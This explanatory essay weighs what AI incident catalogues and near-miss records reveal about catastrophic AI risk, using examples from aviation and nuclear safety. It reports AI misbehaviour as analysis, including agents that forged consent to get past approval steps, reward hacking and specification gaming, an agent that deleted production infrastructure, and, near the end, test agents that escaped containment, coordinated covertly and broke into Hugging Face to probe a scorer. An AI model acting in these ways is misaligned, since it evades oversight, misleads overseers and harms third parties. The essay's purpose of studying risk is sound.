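# Do catalogued AI incidents tell us anything about catastrophic AI risk?

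## What an AI incident is and what the trackers record

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The two best-known public catalogues are the AI Incident Database (AIID), which people edit mainly from news reports, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which gathers and sorts news stories automatically. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs AIM. Together, the catalogues hold more than 21,000 entries, with a good deal of overlap. Most entries concern fraud, faked images, errors, bias or abuse.

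Catastrophic risk, by contrast, is the chance of mass death or of damage on the scale of a national or global disaster. It includes existential risk, the chance of an event that would end humanity or permanently cripple it. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. Whether thousands of smaller events bear on the chance of one depends first on which events the catalogues include, and their criteria differ slightly.

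### The OECD's five terms

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out a shared vocabulary for the OECD's member governments. It classifies events first by whether harm has happened yet, then by how bad the harm is or could be. Four kinds of harm qualify: injury or damage to health, including psychological harm; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment.

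| Term | Harm so far? | Test |
|---|---|---|
| AI hazard | No | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system "could plausibly lead to" any of the four harms |
| Serious AI hazard | No | It could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster |
| AI incident | Yes | It "directly or indirectly leads to" any of the four harms |
| Serious AI incident | Yes | It leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious breach of the rights and laws above, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
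| AI disaster | Yes | A serious incident that disrupts how a community or society functions and "may test or exceed its capacity to cope" from its own resources |

A near miss, meaning an event that could have caused harm but did not, counts as a hazard. The definitions cover a "series of events" as well as a single event because, as Perset and Aranda explain, small incidents can sometimes accumulate into a serious one.

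Disaster is the OECD's most severe category, but a disaster can be local. An AI failure that overwhelmed one town would qualify, even though it would fall far short of a national catastrophe. The OECD's terms cover a catastrophe that has not happened only as a serious hazard, which depends on someone's judgement of what is plausible.

### What the AIID was for

Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, launched the AIID through the Partnership on AI, a non-profit funded by technology companies and governed jointly by companies and civil society groups. McGregor (2020) argued in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* that companies kept making the same mistakes because the field had no collective memory of its failures. He modelled the AIID partly on aviation's accident archive and the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which gives each publicly known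 software flaw a number that everyone can cite.

McGregor wrote for people about to release a product, who could search the archive for similar failures. A product manager designing a recommender for children should find incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate videos. A risk officer whose social network is about to add automatic translation should find the case of a user who was arrested after "good morning" was mistranslated as "attack them". An engineer working on a self-driving car's vision should find the case of a woman in China whom an automated system shamed for jaywalking because her photograph was on the side of a bus. McGregor also expected researchers to use the archive, for instance to track how often incidents involving policing occur. The practical uses all concern repeats of past failures, so a product manager cannot use the archive to find a kind of failure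 that has never happened.

The founder and editors have since said fairly little about larger or future risks, and their claims are modest. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, describe a separate class of record, "issues", for harms that have not yet occurred or been detected. They call these "incidents waiting to happen" and plan to align them with the OECD's hazards. They also write that harms to society as a whole are perhaps among the most pressing to identify, and the hardest to analyse or compare. The AI Incident Database links McGregor's work to an interest in "AI risk" and in building the capacity to insure against it, a wider aim than preventing repeat incidents.

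McGregor also co-authored *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for tracking trends in AI harm but admits that it "will not identify emergent harm mechanisms". The team consulted 42 risk and safety professionals. People who work on threat modelling and safety testing, whom one would expect to care most about catastrophe, were among those with little direct use for the method. Their priorities depend on what models can do and when companies release them.

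### How an event becomes a record

Anyone can submit a link to the AI Incident Database (AIID), which advises people to submit when in doubt. Editors then check the report against a working definition of an incident: an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. They add the report to an existing incident or create a new one. One incident can have many reports; there were already 18 on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes at the time of McGregor's paper.

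This definition is looser than the OECD's because it includes alleged harm and near harm. Paeth and colleagues give the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, Incident 8 in the AIID. If nobody was harmed, this would be a hazard under the OECD's rules.

According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors just send in articles they happen to read about incidents. A few people do much more. The AIID's leaderboard credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, against 93 for the next named contributor, so where one person looks visibly affects the data. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) reports concentrated searches of Balkan and other southeastern European news early in the year, so that batch includes Croatian and Bulgarian deepfake advertisements from 2023 and 2024.

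AIM works without editors, following steps described in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news platform called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. AIM takes the groups that carry AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards groups that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incident, hazard or unrelated. The models then label every article in the group separately, and the group takes the most common label, so a group first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labelled hazards. Another model uses three of the articles to write the title and summary and to assign the type and severity of harm. The software then compares the new record with the ten most similar existing ones and merges any that match.

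AIM adds articles to an event's record for four days, and a story that appears later is likely to become a separate event. This is a problem because lawsuits and investigations often reach the news months after the harm. The OECD does not independently verify the stories. It now describes AIM as an "automated media discourse monitor", which seems about right.

In spring 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID), and 9,218 incidents plus 5,312 hazards in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM). By mid-November the newest AIID record was number 1828, which should be close to the total. At the start of December, AIM listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards. The AIID has been growing faster recently. It added 109 new incident numbers from February to April, 148 from May to July by the count in Atherton's August *AI Incident Roundup*, and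 about 210 in the next three and a half months.

AIM is ten times the size of the other catalogue, but that does not mean it records ten times as many harms. Mengesha and colleagues searched both catalogues for American cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. AIM returned 77 matches for 2025, of which three individual cases remained after the team removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

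### Sorting the records by harm

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, built a taxonomy that first sorts AI harms by whether anyone can observe them. CSET's *Adding structure to AI harm* (2023) defines tangible harm as "observable, verifiable, and definitive", and intangible harm as harm that cannot be directly observed or has no material effect. Tangible harms include injury, financial loss and property damage, while biased treatment or damage to democratic norms will often be intangible. CSET says that data on tangible harm is more consistent and less noisy than data on intangible harm.

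The taxonomy also separates harm that occurred from harm that may occur, and it requires a link between the AI system's behaviour and the harm. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute illustrates this requirement with a child who accidentally calls an expensive number on a phone that has an AI assistant. The assistant is not directly at fault, whereas a hiring tool would be if it discriminated by recommending candidates based on their names.

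When Paeth and colleagues wrote, only 214 of the archive's more than 750 incidents had been labelled under CSET's scheme. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, used a language model to classify the incidents. The resulting AI Incident Tracker belongs to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, whose Risk Repository collects published descriptions of AI risks and arranges them into seven domains. In Mylius's original design, the model first summarised the reports in each AIID record, listed the harms and chose a risk domain. In a second pass, it rated the severity of each harm from the list alone, because commentary in the original articles had been skewing the ratings.

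Mylius's spot checks suggested that about a fifth of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* also reports low agreement between humans. In a pilot with ten incidents, two expert reviewers' agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Several language models matched or beat that figure, but it is low, so the severity ratings deserve less trust than the broad ranking of domains.

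The tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. Malicious use is the largest domain, and the vast majority of it is fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Failures and limitations of AI systems are the second largest. The Initiative also finds that about half of all incidents were intentional, that the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos, and that only 2% of incidents arose before deployment. A laboratory accident with an unreleased model would belong in that 2%.

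The 109 records from February to April 2026 that Atherton sorted by hand show much the same mix. Synthetic-media scams and consumer fraud are the largest group, with 22 records, followed by political misinformation with 16, misuse of people's identity or private data with 12, and sexual deepfakes and harassment with 11. Seven records concern AI agents and workflow tools that went wrong inside file systems, databases or code repositories, and five concern cyberattacks and related misuse.

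### "Catastrophic" as a grade, and the empty categories

The tracker's severity scale has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, across 13 kinds of harm. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the same university, defined the levels for an expert survey, using a scale that builds on work by CSET and Mylius. The tracker's own cut-offs may differ slightly. In the survey's version, physical harm is catastrophic if it causes more than one million deaths or threatens humanity's existence. Catastrophic harm to infrastructure means continental to global collapse, and catastrophic harm to privacy means a total surveillance state or a global loss of privacy. The definitions leave some gaps. For example, severe financial loss stops at $10 billion and catastrophic loss starts at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level.

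This grade differs from catastrophic risk in two ways. An event that killed 500,000 people would be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense, but it would be rated "severe" on the survey's scale. More importantly, the tracker grades harm already done, while risk is about the chance of future harm, so a near miss can be graded "negligible" and still be good evidence of danger. FutureTech used its scale to assess risk, asking experts to spread 100 points across the five levels for each of 24 risks over the years 2025 to 2030.

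The record is also thin in areas other than the top grade. In an earlier version of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* page showed only one incident with more than negligible direct environmental damage. Atherton sorts all 109 records in the spring batch under eleven headings, none of them for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for the theft of a model's weights, the files that would let a thief run it. Some entries do involve loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the direction of the people responsible for it, but they are minor compared with the scenarios that worry safety researchers. In incident 1828, for example, AI agents tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI while a safety-testing firm was evaluating them.

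The empty categories may reflect missing reports rather than an absence of incidents. Mengesha and colleagues describe reporting as a funnel. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise the AI system's part in it, record it and disclose it, and then the catalogue has to pick up the report and judge it within scope. Events can drop out at any stage. Mengesha and colleagues note that governments suppress some terrorism-related incidents for national security reasons. Stolen model weights may cause no harm for months, and the company that lost them has little reason to disclose the theft.

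Even a perfect archive would provide limited evidence about rare events. Suppose that some kind of catastrophe had a 10% chance of happening each year. There would still be about a one-in-three chance of going ten years without one (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). A decade without a catastrophe is therefore evidence against a very high yearly risk, but only weak evidence against a moderate one. This calculation also assumes that AI systems were as dangerous in 2016 as in 2026. Mengesha and colleagues list treating missing data as absence of harm among the four main problems with raw incident counts. Their rule is to abstain when experts' plausible range for a harm spans more than two orders of magnitude.

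### An incident made of other incidents

One entry in the OECD's AIM is hard to fit to the definitions. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute, counted over 300 cases in July in which AI systems escaped their users' control, lied, ignored instructions or acted harmfully. That was nearly double its figure for June. AIM recorded a news story about the count as a single incident, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*.

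Counting the 300 cases as one incident is defensible under the OECD's definition, because a "series of events" may be one incident, but it makes the incident useless as a unit of counting. AIM's total would still have risen by one if the Observatory had found 600 cases. Any of the 300 that made the news separately may already have its own entry, and others, such as a chatbot that ignored an instruction without consequence, would not meet the OECD's test of harm. The explanation that AIM generated for its label mentions "injury to persons via cyberattacks", while the harm types on the same record are psychological harm and harm to the public interest.

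AIM has other entries like this one. An entry dated 1 December combines a test in which OpenAI's models breached a simulated network with a real attack on Canadian government systems, and labels the two a single incident. The test had no victims, and the Canadian attack also has a separate entry with the same date. On that day AIM also logged as a hazard a warning by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that superintelligent AI could reduce the value of the world's assets by up to $500 trillion. AIM's total therefore counts a prediction of catastrophe the same as a malfunction that nearly killed someone.

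People use records like these to argue about catastrophic risk in three ways. Some cite the count, arguing either that catastrophe must be getting likelier because incidents are multiplying, or that the fear is overblown because thousands of entries include no catastrophe. Others treat a single case, such as an agent that tries to break into an outside organisation's website during a test, as a sign of what a more capable system could do. Still others think catastrophe would come from the ordinary harms themselves, as fraud, disinformation and lost trust add up until a society can no longer cope. That argument depends on slow and diffuse harms, which catalogues built from the news are most likely to miss.

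## Whether incident counts and near misses predict catastrophes

A count of recorded AI incidents is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms recorded

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as the number of chatbot conversations or the miles self-driving cars drove. The incident count doubles if people use AI twice as much, if each use becomes twice as likely to cause harm, or if journalists report twice as large a share of the harms. AI systems have become more dangerous to use only if harm per unit of exposure has risen.

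The share of harms recorded has probably been changing too. Atherton, the AIID's lead editor, told TIME that the rise in incidents partly reflects more media scrutiny. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. News coverage is a poor proxy for how much AI is used, but the direction of the trend depends on what the incident count is divided by.

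### Dividing by use

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the terms for American chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm. Nobody publishes the number of these conversations in which the chatbot responded harmfully, so they estimated it. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had compared how well its models respond to difficult conversations of this kind. The team estimated from these figures that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They applied these rates to the estimated number of American users and assumed that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT.

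They did a similar calculation for crashes of self-driving cars, most of which damaged property and injured nobody.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |
| Self-driving miles | 57 million | 187 million | × 3.3 |
| Crashes | 537 | 1,021 | × 1.9 |
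| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 | × 0.58 |

Harmful conversations increased, but exposure increased faster, so harm per exposure fell to about 0.55 of its former level. (That is 1.7 divided by 3. The paper prints the division upside down.)

The AIID alone would have given a different impression, with two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Six of the twelve were individual cases, and the rest were safety tests or general stories. Individual cases therefore tripled, from two to six. For the formula to give that result, the share of harms recorded must have risen about 1.8-fold, since 3 × 0.55 × 1.8 is roughly 3. These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion, but they show how a database can grow while the average conversation gets safer.

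Mengesha and colleagues are only moderately confident in the chatbot result. They simulated the possible trends, assuming that their harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of two and their exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. In the simulation, 58.6% of the weight went to "mitigating", meaning that exposure is rising while harm per exposure falls, 9.8% to "escalating", meaning that both are rising, and 31.6% to "unclassifiable".

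The result also depends heavily on OpenAI's data. The team calculated harmful conversations by multiplying exposure by OpenAI's response rates, so an error in the number of users mostly cancels out when they divide harmful conversations by exposure. The result therefore mostly reflects OpenAI's own finding that its models improved, which the team extended to every other chatbot. If the companion apps that many teenagers use did not improve, the true fall was smaller. The car result, with 91% of the weight on "mitigating", is more reliable because the companies have to report crashes to a federal regulator.

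The method failed for deliberate harms, and the team classed both AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms and deepfake investment scams as unclassifiable. The telecoms company Verizon recorded a fall in breaches at large financial firms from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300, but nobody knows how many attacks failed. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 to 73,000, but older surveys suggest that only about 5% of fraud victims complain to an official body, and nobody counts the attempts. This is a serious gap for predicting catastrophes, because an engineered pandemic or an attack on a power grid would also be deliberate.

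A lower rate per use does not by itself mean a lower risk of catastrophe either. If each use carried a tiny chance of disaster, the yearly risk would depend on that chance multiplied by the number of uses. In the chatbot example, total harm still grew by two thirds.

### Counting AI systems that disobey

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which counts behaviour closer to what safety researchers fear. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how the Observatory works and defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of a system's developers or users. The paper also includes "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be misaligned without being covert, so an agent that openly ignores an order to stop can qualify.

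The team searched X for posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI alongside words for deception or alarm and contained an image or a link to a chat. They found 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model discarded nearly 95% of them, leaving 183,420. A stronger model then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9, and 895 scored at least 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

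Of these, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. None scored 9. The scores reflect both severity and the strength of the evidence, so a serious event supported by a partial screenshot could score 5. In the incident that scored 8, an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him.

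Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, from 65 to 319. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so people talking more about scheming in general probably does not explain the whole rise. However, Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they do not adjust for the growing use of AI agents, and that they have no figure for how many interactions there were in which a system could have schemed but did not.

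If the 1.7-fold rise reflects people's readiness to post, about a 2.9-fold rise is left to explain (4.9 ÷ 1.7). Agents became more prone to scheming per use only if their use grew by less than that. Several popular agents, including the open-source OpenClaw, came out during those five months, so it is quite plausible that their use grew that much. The count therefore cannot show whether agents became more prone to scheming per use.

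The summer figures are even harder to interpret. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) that the observatory recorded 306 incidents in July, up from 158 in June, and had reached 1,664 by 9 August. But the daily average had already peaked at 10.5 in March before falling to about 5.3 in June. In the month to 7 August it was 11.3, only 8% above the March peak. It seems unlikely that the danger from agents halved in the spring and then doubled in July. Changes in what people were using, or in what they chose to post, could easily move the count that much.

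Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that most of the posts this year came from software developers. In one of the less technical cases, an agent used by a gym member in Australia removed somebody else from the waiting list for a morning class. According to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), the observatory also told reporters that a growing proportion of cases show more severe deception and misalignment. If that holds up, it is more informative than the total, because growth in users alone should increase mild and severe cases at about the same rate.

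The observatory may record only a small part of the problem. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a September report by the news site Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour.

### Small accidents and large ones

Most of the observatory's cases did little damage. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think these cases matter anyway, and compare them with near misses in aviation, which can reveal a systemic problem before a crash. Safety engineers have argued for almost a century about when small failures predict large ones.

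Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, proposed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Safety managers usually draw this ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many came to assume that cutting the number of minor accidents would cut major ones in proportion.

Small accidents are a useful guide to large ones when both have the same cause. If 330 people trip on the same loose step, most will be unhurt and one might break a hip, so fixing the step prevents both the harmless falls and the serious one. Similarly, earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude, so seismologists can estimate the long-run rate of big earthquakes in a region partly by counting small ones.

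Major industrial accidents often have different causes from everyday injuries. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. The site's injury rate the year before had been the lowest in its history. An independent panel chaired by James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its processes were safe. The explosion began when workers overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, and a low rate of slips and falls is very weak evidence that such an error is unlikely.

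Earlier releases from the same vent stack were better warnings. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents over the previous decade. Those incidents had already gone part of the way to an explosion, and most lacked only a spark.

Most entries in the AI catalogues resemble the slips and falls. A drop in deepfake advertising would not suggest that a model is less likely to help somebody build a biological weapon. The observatory's cases are more plausibly comparable to vapour releases, at least for people who expect a catastrophe to come from agents that evade their restrictions. Someone who thinks these agents are merely bad at following instructions will group the cases with the slips and falls.

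### What aviation reporting achieved

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 partly for that reason. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days. The system has received over two million reports.

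NASA warns users against estimating how common a problem is from these reports, because people submit them voluntarily. The reports are meant for finding hazards, and a single good report can be enough to identify one. More reports do not necessarily mean more danger. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang found in 2000 that US airlines with more non-fatal incidents had, if anything, slightly lower passenger death rates.

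Fatality risk in American commercial flying fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body of industry and government. Near-miss reporting contributed, as did terrain warnings, collision-avoidance equipment and better training, but their effects are hard to separate. Reporting helped because airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft, so a fault on one probably exists on others, and because regulators could order every airline to fix it.

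Near misses can also accumulate without anyone acting on them. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then reviewed 944,179 commercial flights there since October 2021. It found that a helicopter and an airliner had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. These were excellent warning data because the number of flights was known and it was obvious how a near miss could become a disaster, but few AI records meet either condition.

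### Adding up nuclear precursors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates how likely each near miss was to become a major accident. Its analysts look for precursors, events that complete some of the steps of a known route to such an accident. One precursor occurred in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a relief valve stuck open and operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the operators found the fault in about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later, the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, which was running near full power. The operators there made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

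For each precursor, the analysts estimate how likely damage to the reactor core was, given what had already gone wrong. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply. Core damage might then require the backup generators to fail and the operators to fail to restore power in time. If each failure has a 1 in 100 chance, the conditional probability of core damage is 1 in 10,000, which is above the Commission's precursor threshold of 1 in a million.

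Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of core-damage accidents. Twenty precursors a year at 1 in 10,000 each come to 0.002 accidents a year, or one every 500 years. This estimate depends as much on the conditional probability as on the number of precursors, and the number of precursors is far easier to establish. If the analysts knew only that the conditional probability lay between 1 in a million and 1 in 100, their estimate for the same 20 precursors would range from one accident every 50,000 years to one every five years.

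AI researchers are in a worse position than nuclear engineers because they have no agreed accident sequence. A nuclear engineer could say what else would have to fail before a stuck valve led to a meltdown. In one case in the observatory's data, a coding agent deleted a company's entire production infrastructure, including two and a half years of student submissions. People disagree about whether an event like this could be a step toward catastrophe at all. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that simple incompetence may explain their most damaging cases better than scheming does.

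Human approval, monitoring and the ability to shut a system down should all stop an agent from doing serious damage, but there are no good industry-wide failure rates for these barriers either. It is also unsafe to multiply their failure rates as if the barriers failed independently. According to IT之家, the observatory's cases include agents that inserted fake user messages to simulate consent and forged the authorisation that a human was supposed to give. Unlike a faulty mechanical part, an agent can try to get round the safeguards, and one that forges consent could both defeat the approval step and mislead whoever reads the logs afterwards.

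Finally, reactors of a given design run for decades, whereas AI companies replace their models within months and keep giving them more to do. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that most of the harm so far has been recoverable because agents mainly work with code and data, which people can often restore from backups. The same behaviour from an agent that controlled a power station would do more damage.

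A cruder approach is to rank the warnings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels. Level 0 means no signs of loss of control, level 1 means signs only in research or controlled tests, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) puts three incidents from this summer at level 2, including the one that the model-hosting company Hugging Face reported in July. The levels could help officials agree on what has happened and when to respond. But they are only ranks, so adding up three level 2 incidents does not give a probability.

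### What the absence of a catastrophe shows

The lack of any AI catastrophe so far is much stronger evidence against a very high yearly risk than against a moderate one. If n independent trials each have the same chance p of disaster, the chance of seeing no disasters is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the chance per trial after n trials without a disaster. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 300 patients take a drug and none dies, the drug could still kill up to about 1 in 100.

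Ten years without an AI catastrophe therefore give an upper bound of about 30% for the annual risk, or 26% by the exact formula. This bound is compatible with a risk of zero and is not a best guess.

Counting uses instead of years does not give a much stronger result, because with either unit the upper bound allows for about three catastrophes over the next equal amount of exposure. For example, a billion uses without a catastrophe put the upper bound at three in a billion per use, which allows for about three catastrophes in the next billion uses. When exposure triples in a year, as in the chatbot example, it doesn't take long to reach the next billion.

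Disaster losses are also often heavy-tailed, meaning a few enormous events account for much of the total. If every AI incident cost at least $1 million and losses ten times larger were ten times rarer, one incident in 10,000 would cost over $10 billion. A catalogue of 1,000 incidents would have about a 90% chance of containing none of these (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90). Yet losses between $10 billion and $100 billion would add as much to the long-run average as losses between $1 million and $10 million.

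Aaron Clauset calculated in 2018 that the relative peace among states since 1945 would have to last at least another century before it could be statistically distinguished from a lucky run. Nobody knows whether AI losses follow a pattern similar to that of wars, and the incident catalogues are too patchy for anyone to fit a reliable curve to them.

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are alike. Successive AI models share training methods and safeguards, so one model's record is some evidence about the next, but not about harms the earlier model was incapable of causing. A model that knows too little biology to help design a pathogen will have no pathogen incidents on record, however weak its safeguards are.

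## Whether a single incident can be a warning of catastrophe

One well-documented incident is enough to prove that something can happen, such as an AI agent breaking out of a test environment. It does not establish how much damage an agent could do in a hospital or a power grid, or how often agents break out, which depends on how many had the opportunity. An argument from such an incident to catastrophe always needs an extra step, and people usually disagree about that step.

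### Krakovna's list of AI systems that cheated

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published *Specification gaming examples in AI* in April 2018. Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal goal given to an AI system but not what its designers intended. Krakovna merged several people's lists of such cases into one spreadsheet and added a form through which anyone can suggest more. An entry must describe a clear hack of the stated objective, not just a surprising or poor solution.

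In one entry, OpenAI researchers trained an agent in 2016 to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead the agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average. In another entry, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The arm turned the red brick upside down, which raised the underside without stacking the bricks.

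Krakovna's *Retrospective on the specification gaming examples list* (2019) reports that the list launched with 30 examples, had since gained 20 more, and took her about ten hours of work. She found it useful for persuading people. Someone who hears about one case tends to reply that the designers could just close that loophole, but this is much less convincing when there are 50 different loopholes. The list also helped her distinguish agents that exploit a badly chosen reward, like the boat, from agents that tamper with how the reward is calculated.

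The 50 cases are good evidence that designers find it hard to write down what they want, because the same problem appears in very different programs. They don't show how often this happens, because contributors send in striking or funny cases and nobody submits the training runs in which an agent did the task properly. They are also almost no evidence of how severe the harm could be, because most come from games and simulations, where the worst result was a wasted experiment.

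To know how often a failure happens, somebody has to count the attempts. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, did this for reward hacking, the common name for specification gaming by systems trained with rewards. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a broader set of software tasks. The model could see the scoring code in the research tasks, which may explain much of the gap. The rate can therefore differ fortyfold between two sets of tasks, even for the same model.

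The behaviour has persisted. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files and evaluation code, became more common during a training run for one of its recent research models. OpenAI compares this with the boat race of a decade ago, but the research model went on to break into another company's systems.

### Fire alarms and warning shots

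A warning shot is a limited incident that people take as evidence that a much worse one of the same kind is possible. In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, used a stricter definition that counts an event only if it makes a substantial share of governments and researchers more worried. An incident might be excellent evidence and still not meet his definition because everybody ignores it.

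Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event would persuade everyone that advanced AI was close. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a waiting room. Of the people who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three strangers sat together, somebody reported it in only 38% of the groups. When two of the three were actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% of the real subjects reported it. People saw that the others were calm and concluded that nothing was wrong.

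Smoke is better evidence of fire than a fire alarm, since most alarms are false. Yudkowsky inferred that an alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He saw no equivalent for AI. Researchers who do not know how to solve the remaining problems cannot tell whether the solution is two years away or twenty. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, but the two of them flew in 1903.

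Someone could accept this argument about timing and still expect smaller accidents to alert people to the danger. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, told the research group AI Impacts in 2019 that he saw about a 90% chance of AI being safe without additional intervention. He expected AI to develop gradually, and researchers to notice and correct problems along the way. This would only work if early failures resembled later ones and researchers fixed the cause instead of patching each symptom.

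### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not plan to release. The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 puzzles in which a model has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden text. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it uses in its products. Agents running on the models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

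The intrusion peaked from 11 to 13 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned about a week later, after Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, that its own agents were responsible.

Two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, sent three investigators to OpenAI, including Ajeya Cotra. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to keep apart set up an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Of these agents, 700 took part in the attack. Cotra had previously assumed that a few agents had escaped separately. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, and they were reading each other's messages, so statistically the 700 are closer to one case than to 700 independent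 ones.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to the test, contrary to early reports that they were looking for them. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers they had not found in the intended way. In Krakovna's terms, they were trying to tamper with the reward. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were found, so the attack gained them nothing.

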